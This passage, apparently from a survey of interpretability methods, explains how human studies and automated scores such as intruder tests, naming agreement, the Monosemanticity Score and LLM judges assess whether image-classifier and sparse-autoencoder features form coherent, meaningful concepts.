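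Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, separated the two with a second task. They used topics from philosophy of science journals and chose philosophy students as judges, since lay people might not know the vocabulary. In the odd-one-out task, they matched the intruder's frequency to that of the topic's words so that students could not identify it by its rarity. In the new task, students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. When there were two, four words came from each, and the researchers chose pairs of topics that were especially similar. The same task would suit the ocean surfaces. People would see eight pieces and judge whether they showed one kind of thing or two.

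Even careful experimenters can leave a clue that gives the intruder away. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured this with a language model as the judge and short stretches of protein as the examples, each with the building blocks that activated a feature marked. The judge found 34.6 percent of ordinary intruders but only 15.3 percent of those whose most common marked building block matched that of the real examples. Guessing would find 20 percent, so the judge had apparently relied on this one property. Jedryszek and Crook also calculated that if they marked random positions in the intruder, checking only whether the middle position was marked would identify it 80 percent of the time.

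With images, similar clues could come from sharpness, brightness or the size of the original piece. A crop enlarged from a tiny region looks blurry next to four sharp ones, whatever it shows. Before showing the questions to people, researchers can test them with a few simple rules, such as picking the blurriest image. If such a rule scores well, people's success is only weak evidence that the concept is coherent.

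### Highlighted passages of text

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* applied the test to text. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts during training. Each concept highlights words in the input, and the classifier predicts the label from how much each one highlights. One language model summarises each concept from highlighted passages, and another uses the summary to highlight new passages. Further training brings the classifier's highlights closer to the second model's.

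Language models helped shape these concepts, so passing the test with a language model would be weak evidence that people can understand them. The researchers also ran the test with people. Each question showed four highlighted passages, including one intruder, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ECO-Concept and three older methods on seven classification tasks.

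| Task | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 76.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Beer reviews | 75.0 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 76.7 | 66.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Film reviews | 90.0 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| News articles | 90.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Twitter posts | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 73.3 |
| Scientific citations | 70.0 | 68.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |

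After correction for guessing, ECO-Concept's scores range from 0.60 for citations to 0.87 for films and news. It came first on every task, but some of its leads are tiny. All the published percentages are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 answers for each method on each task. If so, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by only one answer on Twitter posts and one on citations. The leads of 10 to 13 points on restaurants, beer, hotels and news are better evidence, mainly because ECO-Concept is ahead on all four.

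The intruder test may reveal little about redundancy. Concept-Shap scored 85 percent on Twitter posts, but a language model judged only 30 percent of its concepts on that task to be unique. If a method returns the same clear concept five times, people will still find the intruder each time, as long as it doesn't come from one of the copies.

### Right answers without a shared meaning

People can find the intruder without being able to name the concept. For example, they can easily pick out a sharp picture of a wheel from among five nearly identical grey-brown blurs, yet nobody could say what the blurs show. A high score is correct here because the test measures only coherence. The score is misleading only if someone cites it as evidence that people understand the concept.

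People who give the same answer may also have different reasons for it. If five pieces show car tyres and the sixth a face, one person may be thinking of tyres, another of round things and a third of black things. All three would choose the face, but they would make different predictions about whether a black suitcase or a white plate belonged to the concept. A shared misreading can also go unnoticed. People who took Ferrando and colleagues' tangled-branches feature for "bird" would correctly reject an intruder without a bird.

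A concept can be meaningful and still get a low score. If the examples are a fallen tree, a car and a cow that each block a railway track, and the intruder is a signal beside the track, many people would probably pick the cow because it is the only animal. Once they heard the description "things blocking the track", they would easily pick the signal.

Coherence is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output. In another part of the ECO-Concept study, people predicted the classifier's labels for beer reviews. They were right 80.8 percent of the time without explanations, 98.3 percent with ECO-Concept's and 95.0 percent with ProtoTEx's, even though people had found only half of the intruders among ProtoTEx's concepts. People could see the explanations while they predicted, so the highlighted passages may simply have revealed the label.

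Researchers need human participants to find out whether people can name a concept and agree on its meaning. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) used separate tasks to test this with 30 participants. Participants first looked for an intruder among five highlighted image regions, one of which came from a different concept vector. In another task, they labelled concepts in their own words, and in a third, they accepted or rejected labels that other participants had written.

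## How is meaningfulness tested with people?

An odd-one-out test doesn't require people to say what the examples have in common. Researchers also test meaningfulness by asking people to name a concept, match it to a new image, or rate how well they understand it. These measures can give different results for the same concepts.

### Four pieces and one word

In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts are meaningful to people. Thirty people answered 19 questions, the first four for practice. Each question showed two sets of four image pieces, next to the photographs the pieces came from. One set belonged to a single concept, and the other contained random pieces from the same category. People chose the more meaningful set and then described it in one word.

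Participants chose four pieces of one concept over four random pieces 95.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Ghorbani and colleagues call this a baseline test of meaningfulness, but it mainly measures coherence. Pieces of one concept look alike and random pieces usually don't, so a person who picked the more uniform set would nearly always be right, even if it showed four identical grey-brown blurs. To separate meaning from similarity, the two sets would have to be equally uniform, for example four tyres and four pieces of the same unrecognisable texture.

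The naming task comes closer to testing meaning. On average, about 56 percent of people used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it, and 77 percent used one of the two most common words. These shares are higher than the chance that two people agree. For the concept that 19 people called "human" or "person" and 8 called "face" or "head", suppose the other three people each wrote a different word. Two people picked at random would then give the same answer only 46 percent of the time:

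(19 × 18 + 8 × 7) / (30 × 29) ≈ 0.46

The 56 percent is also hard to interpret because nobody named the random sets for comparison. In a category such as police vans, many people might write "van" for any four pieces, especially with the whole photographs shown beside them. But limiting answers to one word can hide agreement, since people who all see sunlight on water may write "water", "ocean" or "reflection".

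*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* reports a more lenient test, in which participants accepted or rejected each other's labels. Agreement exceeded 91 percent on every question, but was lower for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they were seeing. Accepting a label is easier than producing one. A person who would have written "face" may accept "person", and someone with no idea what the regions show may accept any plausible word. The test therefore measures whether people find a label compatible with the images, not whether they had the same idea beforehand.

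### One highlighted region, five candidates

Zhang and colleagues combined naming with a task that has correct answers to find out whether NMF, clustering or PCA splits a classifier's activations into the clearest concepts. They tested each method on three classifiers: ResNet50 and Inception-V3, which sorted ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet50 adapted to recognise 200 species of bird. The 157 people who completed the study online were split into nine groups, each of which saw one method applied to one classifier.

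1. The participant sees a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same category. Five example images illustrate each candidate.
2. The participant picks the candidate that the highlighted region belongs to.
3. The participant describes each of the five candidates in one or two words.
4. After five practice photographs and 15 test photographs, the participant rates the explanations, for instance on how well they help understanding.

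The experimenters took each photograph from the 10 percent that activated the target concept most strongly, so that people wouldn't have to look for something the photograph didn't show, such as a tail in a picture of a dog's head. They let people write their own descriptions because an unsure person could pick the closest label from a ready-made list, which could make the concept look clearer than it is.

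### Measuring agreement between descriptions

If researchers count only identical words, "wheel" and "tyre" disagree as much as "wheel" and "parrot". Zhang and colleagues instead used GloVe, a table that gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. The similarity of two descriptions *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

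cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A concept's score is the average over all pairs of participants.

Suppose three people describe a concept as "wheel", "tyre" and "road", and the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Real vectors are much longer, but the calculation is the same. Each of these has length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

- wheel and tyre: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
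- wheel and road: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- tyre and road: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The average is 1.88 / 3 ≈ 0.63. Counting identical words would have given zero.

Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the method may count "black" and "white" as close although they are opposites. Unrelated words also seldom have a similarity of exactly zero. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore hard to judge without a comparison.

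### Confident without being right

The table shows the average results for the nine groups. Random guessing would match 20 percent of the regions correctly. The last column is a rating out of 5.

| Classifier and method | Regions matched correctly | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet: NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet: clustering | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% | 4.2 |
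| ResNet50, ImageNet: PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% | 4.0 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet: NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% | 3.5 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet: clustering | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% | 3.9 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet: PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% | 3.8 |
| ResNet50, birds: NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% | 4.1 |
| ResNet50, birds: clustering | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% | 3.9 |
| ResNet50, birds: PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% | 3.6 |

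On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts matched about half as many regions as people who saw NMF's, but they were just as confident and said they understood the explanations almost as well. Overall differences in confidence, ratings and similarity of descriptions were not statistically significant for either ImageNet classifier. With Inception-V3, the most accurate group was the least confident, though this could be chance.

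The PCA groups may have done worse than the table suggests, because Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who matched fewer than 3 of the 15 regions (20 percent). Someone who guessed every time would have a 40 percent chance of being excluded, and the remaining guessers would average about 27 percent, which is not far below PCA's 37.8 percent.

These results are a reason not to rely on people's own reports of whether they understand a concept. Kim and colleagues found much the same with saliency maps. Each person in Zhang and colleagues' study saw only one method, which may have contributed to their results. Someone who has seen only PCA's concepts doesn't know how clear a concept could be, and may give 4 out of 5 to whatever seems reasonable.

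With the bird classifier, people did notice the difference. The PCA group was less confident than the other two groups and its descriptions were less alike, both by a statistically significant margin. Birds have a small set of familiar parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, so people may more easily notice when a concept matches none of them. Self-reports can therefore reveal a bad set of concepts, but in this study they did so for only one of the three classifiers.

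The matching task is also limited, because a person can match a region to the right examples by colour and texture without knowing what they show. Of the measures in the study, only the descriptions test whether people agree on a meaning, and on ImageNet their results differed little between methods. This may be because people can agree on a description that is too general. For example, everyone may write "dog" for a PCA concept that mixes a dog's ears, legs and fur.

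### Different concepts need different descriptions

Agreement on "dog" means little if people also write "dog" for the other four candidates. Their descriptions of each concept would have a similarity of 1, but so would their descriptions of different concepts. A study therefore needs a second measure to tell whether people are describing the particular concept or only the category.

*ConEx* uses two measures based on the same word vectors. One is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, which should be high. The other is the average similarity between descriptions of different concepts in the same category, which should be low. Participants saw concepts from ACE, MCD and the paper's new method, also called ConEx.

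| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity for the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity for different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

ConEx's advantage over MCD is much larger in the difference between the rows than in the first row alone, where ConEx scores only slightly better. With ACE and MCD, two people's descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than descriptions of two different concepts, so much of the apparent agreement probably came from the shared category. ConEx also did best on the other tasks, with people matching 72 percent of its regions correctly and recognising 70 percent of its concepts.

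Participants described only the concepts they recognised, so the similarity scores leave out the most obscure ones. A method with a few clear concepts and many meaningless ones could therefore score well on both measures. Readers also need the share of recognised concepts to interpret these scores.

ConEx also had an advantage because it starts from words to find concepts. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each category, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation program looks for them in the photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute if the program finds it in at least 15 percent of the category's images and if it covers enough of the object. Every concept therefore has a name from the start, so it isn't surprising that people can name it again. Methods that don't start from words can also get distinct descriptions. In Grobrügge and colleagues' study, HU-MCD, which starts from outlines without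 labels, had a difference of 0.21. A drawback of ConEx's approach is that it can't find a concept for which GPT-4o has no words.

### Ratings from one to five

Rating scales are quicker than naming and matching, so people can judge many more concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used one to evaluate FaCT, an image classifier that passes its activations through a sparse autoencoder before making a prediction. They randomly chose 200 of its concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and added 60 single units from the kind of network FaCT builds on for comparison. Thirty-eight volunteers were each given 46 of these to rate from 1 (least interpretable) to 5, based on the ten images that activated each one most strongly.

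The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the single units, in both early and late layers. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' participants, each volunteer saw both kinds and could compare them, which may be why the ratings differed so clearly.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used the survey to test whether highlighting the part of each image that activates a concept helps. They showed each FaCT concept with and without highlighting, but no participant saw both versions of a concept. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The rating rose by 2.5 points for a concept that responds to upward-facing curves, presumably because people who saw ten photographs without highlighting couldn't tell that the curve was what they had in common.

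The half-point increase is probably too high an estimate for concepts in general. The comparison concentrates on concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those low averages would have been due to chance, so new raters would probably have scored the same concepts higher even without highlighting.

The rating scale also has two limits. The instructions asked people how "interpretable and consistent" they found each concept, so a low rating could mean that the images showed nothing recognisable or several recognisable things. Ratings also have no correct answer, so someone who is confident that a concept is about birds will give it a 5 even if it is actually about branches.

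Participants in the *ConEx* study also rated the method's concepts for ten ImageNet categories on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts fitted the category. The paper gives no such ratings for other methods. Ratings varied little in Zhang and colleagues' study, so high scores for a single method are weak evidence.

### Does a meaningful concept need a name?

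The instructions for the FaCT survey included an example of a concept that is visually clear but hard to put into a word. Such a concept would score badly in a naming test, but the 2019 criterion doesn't require people to be able to express the meaning they share. People often recognise things they can't describe. For instance, most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

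Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell apart the examples that activate it and those that don't, even if that meaning doesn't fit into a few words. Their odd-one-out test therefore used no descriptions. They took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven, when guessing would give 20 percent.

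This shows that judges can do the task without a written description, but not that the features lacked names. The judges may well have thought "dates" or "legal terms" to themselves. To find a meaningful concept without a name, a study would have to look for features whose examples people sort correctly but describe differently.

### New words for a model's concepts

A concept may lack a name because nobody has needed one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, so researchers should coin new words for the concepts they find in models. They compare these words to the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which English speakers can explain but have no single word for.

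They also argue that familiar names encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the unit's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out yet. In a naming test, high agreement on "sentiment" would therefore show only that people chose the same existing word.

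Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. They had Gemma write and score several answers to each of many requests. They then added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only that word's vector, so that asking for an answer with the quality the word names would favour the answers Gemma had scored highest. The word stands for whatever Gemma scores as good. When asked for more of this quality, Gemma gave effusive answers, and it refused at least one request for the opposite. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of answer and 3.2 for the second. The difference is modest, but the experiment shows how someone could explore an unfamiliar concept by using a word for it.

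In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they prompted Gemma with "give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" works as a word for brevity with these models, but it would mislead a person.

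They checked each description by substituting it for the new word and measuring how much of the intended change in the answers it produced. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced 92 percent of the change on average, the model's longer descriptions produced 83 percent, and the best single-word synonyms produced only 39 percent. The experiment measured the words' effect on a model, not people's understanding of them. It still suggests that a concept can be hard to name in one word but easy to describe in a few sentences, in which case a test like ACE's would underrate it.

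### Teaching without words

People can also learn a concept from examples alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They then taught these concepts to four of the world's best grandmasters.

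In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for one by checking whether it can be taught. The method has four steps.

1. A program searches AlphaZero's activation space for directions that could explain why it prefers one sequence of moves to another.
2. It keeps directions that contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between people.
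3. It keeps those that help another AI system, with no prior knowledge of the concept, to solve a related task.
4. The remaining directions supply chess positions, and the grandmasters look for the best move before and after studying AlphaZero's choices.

In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. After seeing examples like this, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Schut and colleagues write that communicating such concepts may require new language, and that they avoided this need by relying on the players' ability to generalise from positions.

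The study tests whether people can use a concept, which is stricter than asking whether they think they understand it. But it has only four participants and compares them with their own earlier performance, so practice with this kind of puzzle could explain some of the improvement. The concepts could also be partly put into words. The grandmasters commented on AlphaZero's plans, and the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. No single word describes one of these plans, for example, but "bring the queen back to regroup on the other side" describes it fairly well.

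The result also depends on who the students were. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because they might be just skilled enough to learn the concepts. A beginner shown the same positions would probably learn nothing from them and report that they had no meaning.

### Sharing and checking a concept without a name

A concept that people can recognise but not name is awkward to use in an explanation. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts can pass it on only by showing more positions, and an engineer who finds a nameless pattern in a classifier can't write in a report what the classifier relies on. Hewitt and colleagues use this point to argue that existing words are not enough. They accept that a long description might be possible for any concept, but ask readers to imagine having to describe a house each time they wanted to mention one. Short words can also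 be combined with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their argument therefore supports giving concepts new names rather than leaving them unnamed.

Coining a word for a feature isn't enough to make people understand it. If an engineer calls a feature "blick" and shows colleagues ten images of it, they can refer to the feature, but each may have a different idea of what the word covers. In ordinary language, people correct such differences by using a word and noticing when others object.

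Names also make a concept easier to check. If a person names a feature "upward-facing curves", anyone can test whether it responds to a smile, a bowl and a hammock. "I can see what these have in common" offers no specific prediction to test, and it may be as unreliable as the confidence of Zhang and colleagues' PCA groups.

A nameless concept can still be tested if several people study the same examples and then sort new images independently. If their choices match each other's and also match the feature's activations, they have all learned something accurate about the feature, whatever they call it. Free-text descriptions, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues collected for features of six vision models, can't reveal this agreement. But the test needs new images that people with different interpretations would sort differently. A black suitcase and a white plate can show whether someone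 has learned "tyre", "black things" or "round things", but an experimenter would think of including them only after putting those interpretations into words.

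## Can automated measures replace human judges?

Testing concepts with people is slow. In Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test, 30 people gave 450 answers about 15 of ACE's concepts. At the same rate, the 3,103 SAE features in *ConceptScope* would need about 93,000 answers. A researcher who changed one setting of the SAE would have to start again. Researchers therefore look for scores that a program can compute and that rank features as people would.

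To check an automated score, researchers usually correlate it with people's judgements of the same features. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rankings. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so the level of agreement between them is a reasonable target for a program.

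### Matching features to human labels

One approach reuses labels that people have already supplied. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compares the places where a unit is most active with areas that people have outlined and named. As Li and colleagues write it, the overlap is

|M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The overlap between a unit and a label is the area where the unit is strongly active and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. Suppose we divide a photograph into small squares. If the unit is strongly active in 40 squares, tyres cover 50, and 30 squares belong to both, then 60 squares belong to at least one, and the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5. The unit is named after the label with the highest overlap.

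This method can only find what somebody has labelled. It would be unable to name the ships' masts in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' study, because nobody had outlined them. The names also depend on which labelled dataset is used, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they switched from one to another.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, and photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They counted a feature as active in an image if its activation was above zero, and measured its match with an attribute by

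F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 100 photographs show a striped belly, and a feature is active in 80 of them and in 40 photographs without one, its F₁ score is 160 / (160 + 40 + 20) ≈ 0.73.

An SAE may split one attribute between features, so that one is active for striped bellies on small birds and another for striped bellies on large birds. Klotz and colleagues' program therefore combines up to three features. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images which that feature covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. A larger SAE is more likely to match an attribute by chance, so the program subtracts an untrained SAE's score.

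A feature can also match an attribute because it responds to something else that often appears with that attribute. If most striped birds in the collection sit on branches, a feature for branches will match "striped". To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes, they used the generator to remove one kind of object, such as umbrellas. They checked the results with a classifier and by eye.

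The second score measures how the matched features respond to these edits. Suppose the features for "spotted breast" switch on in 40 percent of the edited pairs, and those for "plain breast" switch off in 30 percent. The score is the first change minus the second, 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

The two scores can diverge. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved as the SAE grew to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores tended to rise together on birds, but their correlation was close to zero or negative on everyday scenes. A good match with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents the labelled thing unless the feature also responds when that thing changes.

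Klotz and colleagues used the labels as a substitute for human judgement and didn't show the features to people. A feature therefore gets no credit for capturing something clear but unlabelled. The researchers acknowledge that the quality and detail of the labels limit the method.

### How alike are the examples?

Other scores need no labels, because they measure how similar a feature's examples are. The Monosemanticity Score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, averages the similarity of pairs of images and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

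MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here *aᵢ* is the feature's activation for image *i*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *sᵢⱼ* is the cosine similarity between the activations of images *i* and *j* in a separate network, usually DINOv2.

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of koalas and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. It is inactive for every other image, so any pair that includes one of those images has a weight of zero.

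| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First koala, second koala | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First koala, ruler | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second koala, ruler | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.81 |

The score is 0.81 / 1.70 ≈ 0.48. If the ruler's activation were only 0.1, the score would rise to about 0.75. Weak responses to unrelated things therefore lower the score only a little, and nobody has to decide how many top images to include.

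To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers asked 71 online workers about 1,000 pairs of features. Workers saw the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority's choice matched the score 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 percent, little better than chance, when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8.

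The 82.8 percent agreement rate applies if score gaps of every size between 0 and 0.9 are equally common, and the researchers chose pairs to cover that whole range. Most features have closer scores. In two of the study's SAEs, the scores had standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.19, so the typical gap between two random features is around 0.2 or less. Agreement was 66 percent for gaps between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that people would agree with the score on roughly two-thirds of random pairs. The score can separate very uniform features from very mixed ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two ordinary features is clearer.

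The values also depend on the network that measures similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that the original units in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01 on average with DINOv2, but 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. The two versions of the score agreed with human judgments at about the same rate, so either can be used to rank features. But a score of 0.5 would be excellent when measured with DINOv2 and ordinary when measured with CLIP.

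The workers judged similarity, so their answers support using the score to measure similarity, but not meaning. A feature that responds only to two copies of the same photograph would score close to 1, even if it told us little. When Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole SAEs, it barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four measures, all computed from the examples' positions in another network's activation space. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see a common theme, "polysemanticity" whether there are several distinct themes, "similarity" how close two concepts are, and "redundancy" how much a whole set of concepts repeats itself. The last two compare concepts with each other, which the Monosemanticity Score does not do.

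Human answers can also be used to develop new scores. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). In a forced-choice test, participants saw examples for a unit and then picked which of two new images activates it strongly. The published data include each person's confidence and reaction time.

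The researchers used the data to test whether people find a unit easier to understand if its activation has a clear peak at one place in the image, or if it responds to few images. Neither property was meaningfully related to people's success, so an automated measure apparently has to take into account what the images show. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced a score for single units that does this by using a model of image similarity in place of people in the forced-choice test.

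### Coherent words

Li and colleagues took their measures for language models from research on topic models, and checked them with a method from psychological testing. They used 100 single units and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Three people rated each concept from 1 to 5 on the words that activate it (the input side) and on the words it makes the model more likely to produce (the output side). One SAE feature responded to "north", "west" and "eastern", and made "ward", "bound" and "coast" more likely. Another responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

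Before comparing the measures with people, Li and colleagues checked whether they were reliable. A measure that gives the same concept a high score today and a low one tomorrow can't agree with people both times. They ran each measure twice and correlated the results, then checked whether it gave similar results on ten different batches of text. For the second check they used Cronbach's alpha:

α = J / (J − 1) × (V − ΣVⱼ) / V

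*J* is the number of batches, *Vⱼ* is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch *j*, and *V* is the variance of their total scores across batches. Suppose there are two batches, each with a variance of 1. If each concept has the same score on both batches, the totals have a variance of 4, and α is 2 × (4 − 2) / 4 = 1. If the scores on the two batches are uncorrelated, the totals have a variance of 2, and α is 0.

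Li and colleagues required each measure to reach 0.9 on both checks. The two measures based on how often words occur together failed the second because their results depended too much on the batch of text. Measures based on word vectors passed both. A measure that used GPT-4 to describe each concept and predict its activations failed the first check because GPT-4's answers varied from run to run.

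The table shows Kendall's correlation between several measures and people's ratings. Ignoring ties, this correlation is the share of concept pairs that the measure and the people rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The last row shows the average correlation between two people's ratings.

| Measure | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of word vectors | 0.56 | 0.67 |
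| Distance between word vectors | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 describes and predicts | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Another person | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On the input side, cosine similarity ranked about 78 percent of pairs in the same order as people did, while two people agreed with each other on about 88 percent. Cosine similarity costs almost nothing to compute, but the GPT-4 score cost about a dollar per concept and did no better. GPT-4's poor result on the output side isn't surprising, since it was given only text that activated the concept.

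Small choices in the formula can matter a lot. On the input side, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the program used the distance between the same word vectors instead of the angle. A researcher who tried only distance might have concluded that word vectors don't capture what people find readable. Li and colleagues recommend cosine similarity, which uses the angle, over the other measures they tested.

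### Language models take the odd-one-out test

A language model can also answer the same questions as a human judge. Paulo and Belrose took their odd-one-out test themselves and also gave it to several models. Each question had five passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Four passages activated the feature about equally strongly and had the active tokens marked. The fifth did not activate it and had random tokens marked.

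The human judges averaged 65 percent accuracy. Across the 56 features, their accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The table gives Pearson correlations for all the automated judges.

| Judge | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |
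| Embedding score | 0.48 |

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, because the human judges answered only 10 to 20 questions on most features. With 15 questions, a feature whose true accuracy is 65 percent will often score 12 points too high or too low by chance. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores matched one judge's about as closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but had a correlation of only 0.69 with the other's.

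However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, who had designed the questions and knew from studying SAEs what patterns to expect in a feature. Lay people found fewer intruders than experts among CRAFT's image crops, and the same could be true of text. The result shows that a language model can stand in for two specialists. It is useful for comparing SAEs but is weaker evidence about explanations intended for the public.

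A high correlation also doesn't mean that Claude and the people were equally accurate. The people usually scored higher. A researcher who kept only the features on which Claude was right at least 80 percent of the time would lose some features that people understand well.

Another of Paulo and Belrose's experiments suggests how a language model picks the odd passage out of five. All five passages activated the feature, but one did so much more strongly or weakly than the others. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b found the odd one 51 percent of the time. When four came from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest, it found the odd one only about 13 percent of the time, less than the 20 percent expected from guessing. The model may have been looking for the passage that fits the pattern least. A very clear example among four vague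 ones fits the pattern best, so the model would rarely choose it.

The embedding score in the last row of the table is adapted from the forced-choice task and takes much less computation. A small network with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a vector, and the program checks whether a new passage that activates the feature lies closer to other activating passages than to passages that don't activate it. The network probably can't use the marks around the active tokens, so the score compares whole passages. A feature that responds to the word "not" would score badly if the passages around it had nothing else in common.

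AI models can judge images too. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, judged sets of four generated images for 100 SAE features. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The images were generated with three methods, and the people and both AI models gave the same method the highest scores. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to agree on the best of three methods than on which of 100 features are clear.

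### Describe the feature, then predict its activations

The most common automated test for features of language models comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. Li and colleagues used it for comparison. It tests the feature's description as well as the feature itself.

1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature strongly, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
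2. A language model receives the description and new passages without activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the true activations, usually by their correlation.

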